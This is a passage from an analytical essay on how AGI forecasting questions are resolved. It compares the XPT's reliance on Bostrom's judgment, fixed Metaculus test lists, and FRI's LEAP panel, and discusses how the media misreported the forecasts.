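Both forecasts are close to the superforecasters' real median of 20.5%. Carla's is low because she doubts that AGI will arrive by 2050. Dev thinks it probably will, but he expects Bostrom to be dead, silent or unconvinced. Someone who sees only the final column can't tell which of these reasons led to a low forecast.

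High forecasts are easier to interpret. Suppose a forecaster gives 75% for 2100, as the median superforecaster did, and thinks there is at most a 5% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI if it didn't exist. She must then think there is at least a 74% chance that AGI will exist by that date. She must also think there is at least a 75% chance that Bostrom, or whoever replaces him, would affirm it if it existed.

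Doubts about Bostrom as a judge also affect the date the forecasts imply for AGI. If the superforecasters' median probability that he will have affirmed AGI rises in a straight line after 2050, it reaches 40% around 2068 and 50% around 2077. If they expected him to affirm AGI 80% of the time when it existed, and never by mistake, a 40% chance of an affirmation would mean a 50% chance of AGI. The chance of AGI would then reach 50% around 2068, nine years before the chance of an affirmation does. The 80% is only an illustration, because nobody asked the superforecasters how reliable they thought Bostrom was.

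### How Bostrom disappears from the reporting

In his TIME article, Henshall explained that the superforecasters' question was about Bostrom affirming that AGI exists. But when he summarized three ways of predicting when AGI will arrive, he put the superforecasters "much further out at 2070". He didn't mention Bostrom in the summary, and he gave a year that no superforecaster had been asked for.

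The other two approaches were also about different events. Epoch's model gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2033. In a large survey, the median AI researcher gave a 50% chance that, before 2048, machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Superforecasters may well have been more sceptical about AI than those researchers, but some of the gap between 2048 and 2070 could come from doubts about Bostrom.

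FRI made a similar mistake with its own data. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts and superforecasters, asked what percentage of panelists in 2030 would choose "rapid" as the best description of recent AI progress. The average answer was 23%, which FRI's report at first presented as a 23% chance of a rapid scenario. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, shows why the mistake matters and credits another forum user, Yarrow Bouchard, with spotting it.

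Even a question about which description the panel would choose most often wouldn't give the probability of rapid progress. In titotal's example, someone thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance, that the panel would recognize it 90% of the time, and that the panel would wrongly report it 20% of the time. The same formula gives 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20, or about 36%. Doubt about the panel raises the forecast here because there is a 77% chance that the panel will have no rapid progress to recognize and could wrongly report it, but only a 23% chance that there will be rapid progress to miss.

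The actual question asked for a share of the vote rather than a probability. A panelist could be certain that 23% would choose "rapid", and so be certain that it would not win a majority. FRI corrected the wording after the criticism, and David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, admitted misreading the question. If a superforecaster and the researchers who wrote the question could both confuse a judgment about an event with the event itself, some XPT participants probably gave their probability of AGI instead of their probability that Bostrom would affirm it.

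### Objections to relying on Bostrom

Critics have made some of the objections below about AI forecasting in general, while others follow from the choice of Bostrom.

Bostrom may die or say nothing about whether AGI exists. None of the rationales that Hadshar quotes discusses his death. The full question reportedly provides a substitute panel, so it could still be resolved if he died. But the panel would have to guess what Bostrom would have thought of systems he never saw, and this would get harder the longer he had been dead. His silence would be easier to deal with, since someone could write to him and ask.

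A written test also needs people to carry it out. In discussing the "advanced AI" question, one XPT team noted that AGI could change the world so radically, for instance by causing human extinction, that nobody could run the tests.

Bostrom's definition is private, and he may change it. If he becomes harder to impress as machines improve, a system could meet his 2022 standard for AGI but fail his 2035 standard. The best reply is that nobody else has a stable definition either. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, reports that his fellow forecaster Misha Yagudin knew of at least five ways to make "human-level AGI" precise. Question writers can leave the term vague, so that forecasters talk about slightly different things, or put a lot of work into specifying it, and Sempere thinks neither option is great. Naming a judge avoids that choice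 and still gives a definite answer.

Sempere's restaurant example shows how a precise specification can go wrong. The owners might design a new menu and a new kind of visit to suit machines, instead of automating the existing jobs. A test that counts how many of a waiter's tasks a machine can do could miss this change. Bostrom could notice it and decide how much it matters.

However, a definite answer can still be wrong. Bostrom's answer is better than a coin toss, which would also settle the question, only if it depends on evidence about AI. There is some reason to expect that people would treat it as if it does. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 project in which FRI brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical of the danger. For both groups, learning whether their own peers had changed their minds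 about the risk would be among the most informative things. The researchers thought the most likely reason was that when someone whose reasoning you trust changes their mind, it suggests that new information has come to light. A "yes" from Bostrom would be informative in the same way, though mainly to people who already trust him.

Bostrom may also take a while to say that AGI exists. A delay probably matters little for the later deadlines. If he affirmed AGI three years after it arrived, the superforecasters' 20.5% chance of an affirmation by 2050 would correspond to about a 24% chance of AGI by 2050. It matters much more for the 2030 deadline, because a three-year delay would exclude any system that arrived after 2027. Having someone ask him every year could shorten the delay.

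Asking a fixed question every year would also help with ambiguous remarks. If only a direct "yes" counted, nobody would need to decide whether a comment about self-aware agents amounts to an affirmation. But a philosopher may reasonably refuse to answer a vague question with one word, and the refusal would then count as a "no" even if the philosopher mostly agreed.

Judges can have interests of their own. Bostrom has no AI company to promote, but he has spent much of his career warning about advanced AI. He might announce AGI to draw attention to the danger, or hold back to avoid adding to the hype, and it is hard to say which is more likely. The effect of a financial interest is also hard to predict. Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* resolved "no", even though a lab could have gained a lot of publicity from the claim. Perhaps the labs also worried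 about ridicule or regulation.

The forecasters' incentives may be a bigger problem. Sempere points out that a prize is worth less if it arrives after AI has made everyone rich, which encourages people to bet against that outcome. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that Bostrom will affirm AGI, and values a dollar half as much in a world where he does. In a betting market that settles when the answer is known, she should pay only about 33 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if he affirms it. The market price would then understate her forecast. Reciprocal scoring avoids this because it pays out early.

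Finally, the answer depends on who the judge is, as the contrast with Huang shows. Forecasters knew the judge was Bostrom and could take his standards into account, so the choice didn't make the question unfair to them. But it does make the result less useful to everyone else, because his "yes" might mainly reflect a lower standard than other people's.

An alternative is to let each forecaster judge the outcome. In the 2023 project, Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants when, if ever, they expected to agree that AI had displaced humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics. Yet the two groups gave almost the same probability, 88% and 90%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow from powerful AI, and perhaps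 about what counts as displacing humans. With this design, forecasters don't have to guess someone else's standard, but their forecasts can't be scored against a shared outcome.

### A fixed list of tests

The XPT's question on "advanced AI" needed no verdict from Bostrom. It asked when a single system would pass a long Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems and learn *Montezuma's Revenge*. Hadshar gives these medians:

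| Group | 5% chance by | 50% chance by | 95% chance by | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 2035 | 2060 | 2120 | 32–34 |
| All experts | 2029 | 2046 | 2097 | 23–24 |
| Domain experts | 2029 | 2046 | 2100 | 9 |

Hadshar notes that, taken at face value, the superforecasters' answers imply that this list is easier to satisfy than Bostrom's standard for AGI. They gave advanced AI a 50% chance by 2060, while a straight line between their median forecasts for the Bostrom question gives about 31% by that year. But the same gap could appear if the two standards were equally hard to meet and the forecasters expected Bostrom to have affirmed AGI by 2060 in only about 63% of the cases where it existed.

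A list of tests is easier to check than Bostrom's opinion, but XPT teams worried that nobody would test a system on *Montezuma's Revenge*. That objection looks stronger now than it did in 2022, because today's models can very likely handle the general questions and the programming problems. The date may therefore largely depend on whether anyone runs the Turing test and the game test.

Metaculus uses similar lists for its two AGI questions. Anthony (2020) opened the easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, in January 2020. According to The Decoder, its tests include solving the mathematics section of the SAT (a US college admissions exam) from a picture and exploring all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*. A single system must pass every test and be able to explain how it works. The harder question adds a physical task. According to a copy of its text on the Longterm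 Wiki, a machine must assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions.

Fixed criteria let readers see how opinion changes. When the XPT closed in October 2022, Metaculus forecasters had median dates of 2028 for the easier question and 2040 for the harder one. By July 2026 the dates were September 2027 and November 2030. The date for the harder question had moved about ten years closer, while the other had hardly moved. Perhaps the remaining uncertainty about the easier question is mostly about whether anyone will bother to test a system on it. The Decoder once reported a forecast of January 2026, and that date passed without the question resolving.

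*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says the harder list is too strict in one way and too lenient in another. Robotics lags behind other abilities, so AI could do remote office jobs well before it could build the car, yet nothing in the list requires a system to pursue long projects or produce new scientific insights. The review also treats the XPT's "advanced AI" question as if it had Metaculus's definition, although Hadshar says the XPT question contains only some of the harder question's criteria. A precise list is less helpful if people who cite the forecast confuse its criteria with those of another question.

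A list does not remove human judgment entirely either. The harder question includes a Turing test that Metaculus's administrators must judge to be well designed. Their decision is much narrower than Bostrom's, but forecasters still have to predict it.

### A panel or a council

FRI combined a written definition with a large group of judges when it surveyed LEAP panelists in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the question: how likely is it that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists? The definition requires a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

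- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% probability that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that this happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

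FRI's heading says the median forecast is that AGI "will occur by 2050", but the forecast is about when a majority of a panel will agree that AGI exists, and it assumes that they eventually will. Multiplying the medians gives a rough chance without that assumption, which is about 40% by 2050 (0.80 × 0.50) and passes 50% only in the late 2050s. The 40% is still much higher than the superforecasters' 20.5% for Bostrom by 2050, but the different definition, the use of a panel and four years of progress in AI could all have contributed to the gap.

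A majority vote makes one person's death or eccentricity unimportant, and it limits the effect of commercial interests. *Introducing LEAP* counts 339 experts in its four main groups, including 20 in the industry group who worked for one of five leading AI companies. Those 20 could change the result only if the vote was close. The written definition also gives the panelists a common standard, but it would exclude a system that could do all the work at six times the cost of people. Bostrom could decide that the price was irrelevant.

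The panel may not last. FRI plans to run LEAP through 2028, but the question extends to 2100, so someone would have to keep recruiting panelists for another 72 years. New members could change the majority's opinion without any change in AI.

In his exchange with titotal, Ezra Karger of FRI defended LEAP's use of questions about what the panel will say. He gave the example of Bob, a stubborn panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Karger argued that asking Bob what his peers will say is still useful, because researchers can reward him for getting it right. titotal replied that one number can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. A forecast of 50% could come from someone who trusts the panel and is unsure about AI, or from someone who thinks the panel will answer at random.

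A resolution council is a smaller group whose members would examine the evidence on a hard case and reach a decision, instead of just answering a survey. Metaculus already has one for ambiguous or disputed outcomes, according to the Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus resolution council*. It could settle the *Montezuma's Revenge* problem by deciding whether an existing system would learn the game if someone set it up, even if nobody had. It would also have time to investigate whether a system's results depended on special preparation for a test. But because a council has only a few members, choosing them matters nearly as much as choosing Bostrom did, and someone has to pay them or persuade them to volunteer for decades.

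Question writers can use more than one of these designs. Sempere recommends considering several overlapping questions about the same vague idea, as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US think tank, did in its report *Future Indices*. For LEAP, titotal suggests asking directly for the probability of each scenario, then what the panel will choose, and then how many panelists would agree if the forecaster's own view is right. An XPT version could have asked for the probability of AGI on a stated definition, the probability that Bostrom affirms it, and the probability that he affirms it if it exists. Those three answers would have made it possible to distinguish Carla from Dev. Sempere warns that bundles take more resources and that forecasters can find near-identical questions dull, but two extra questions would have been a small addition to a four-month tournament.
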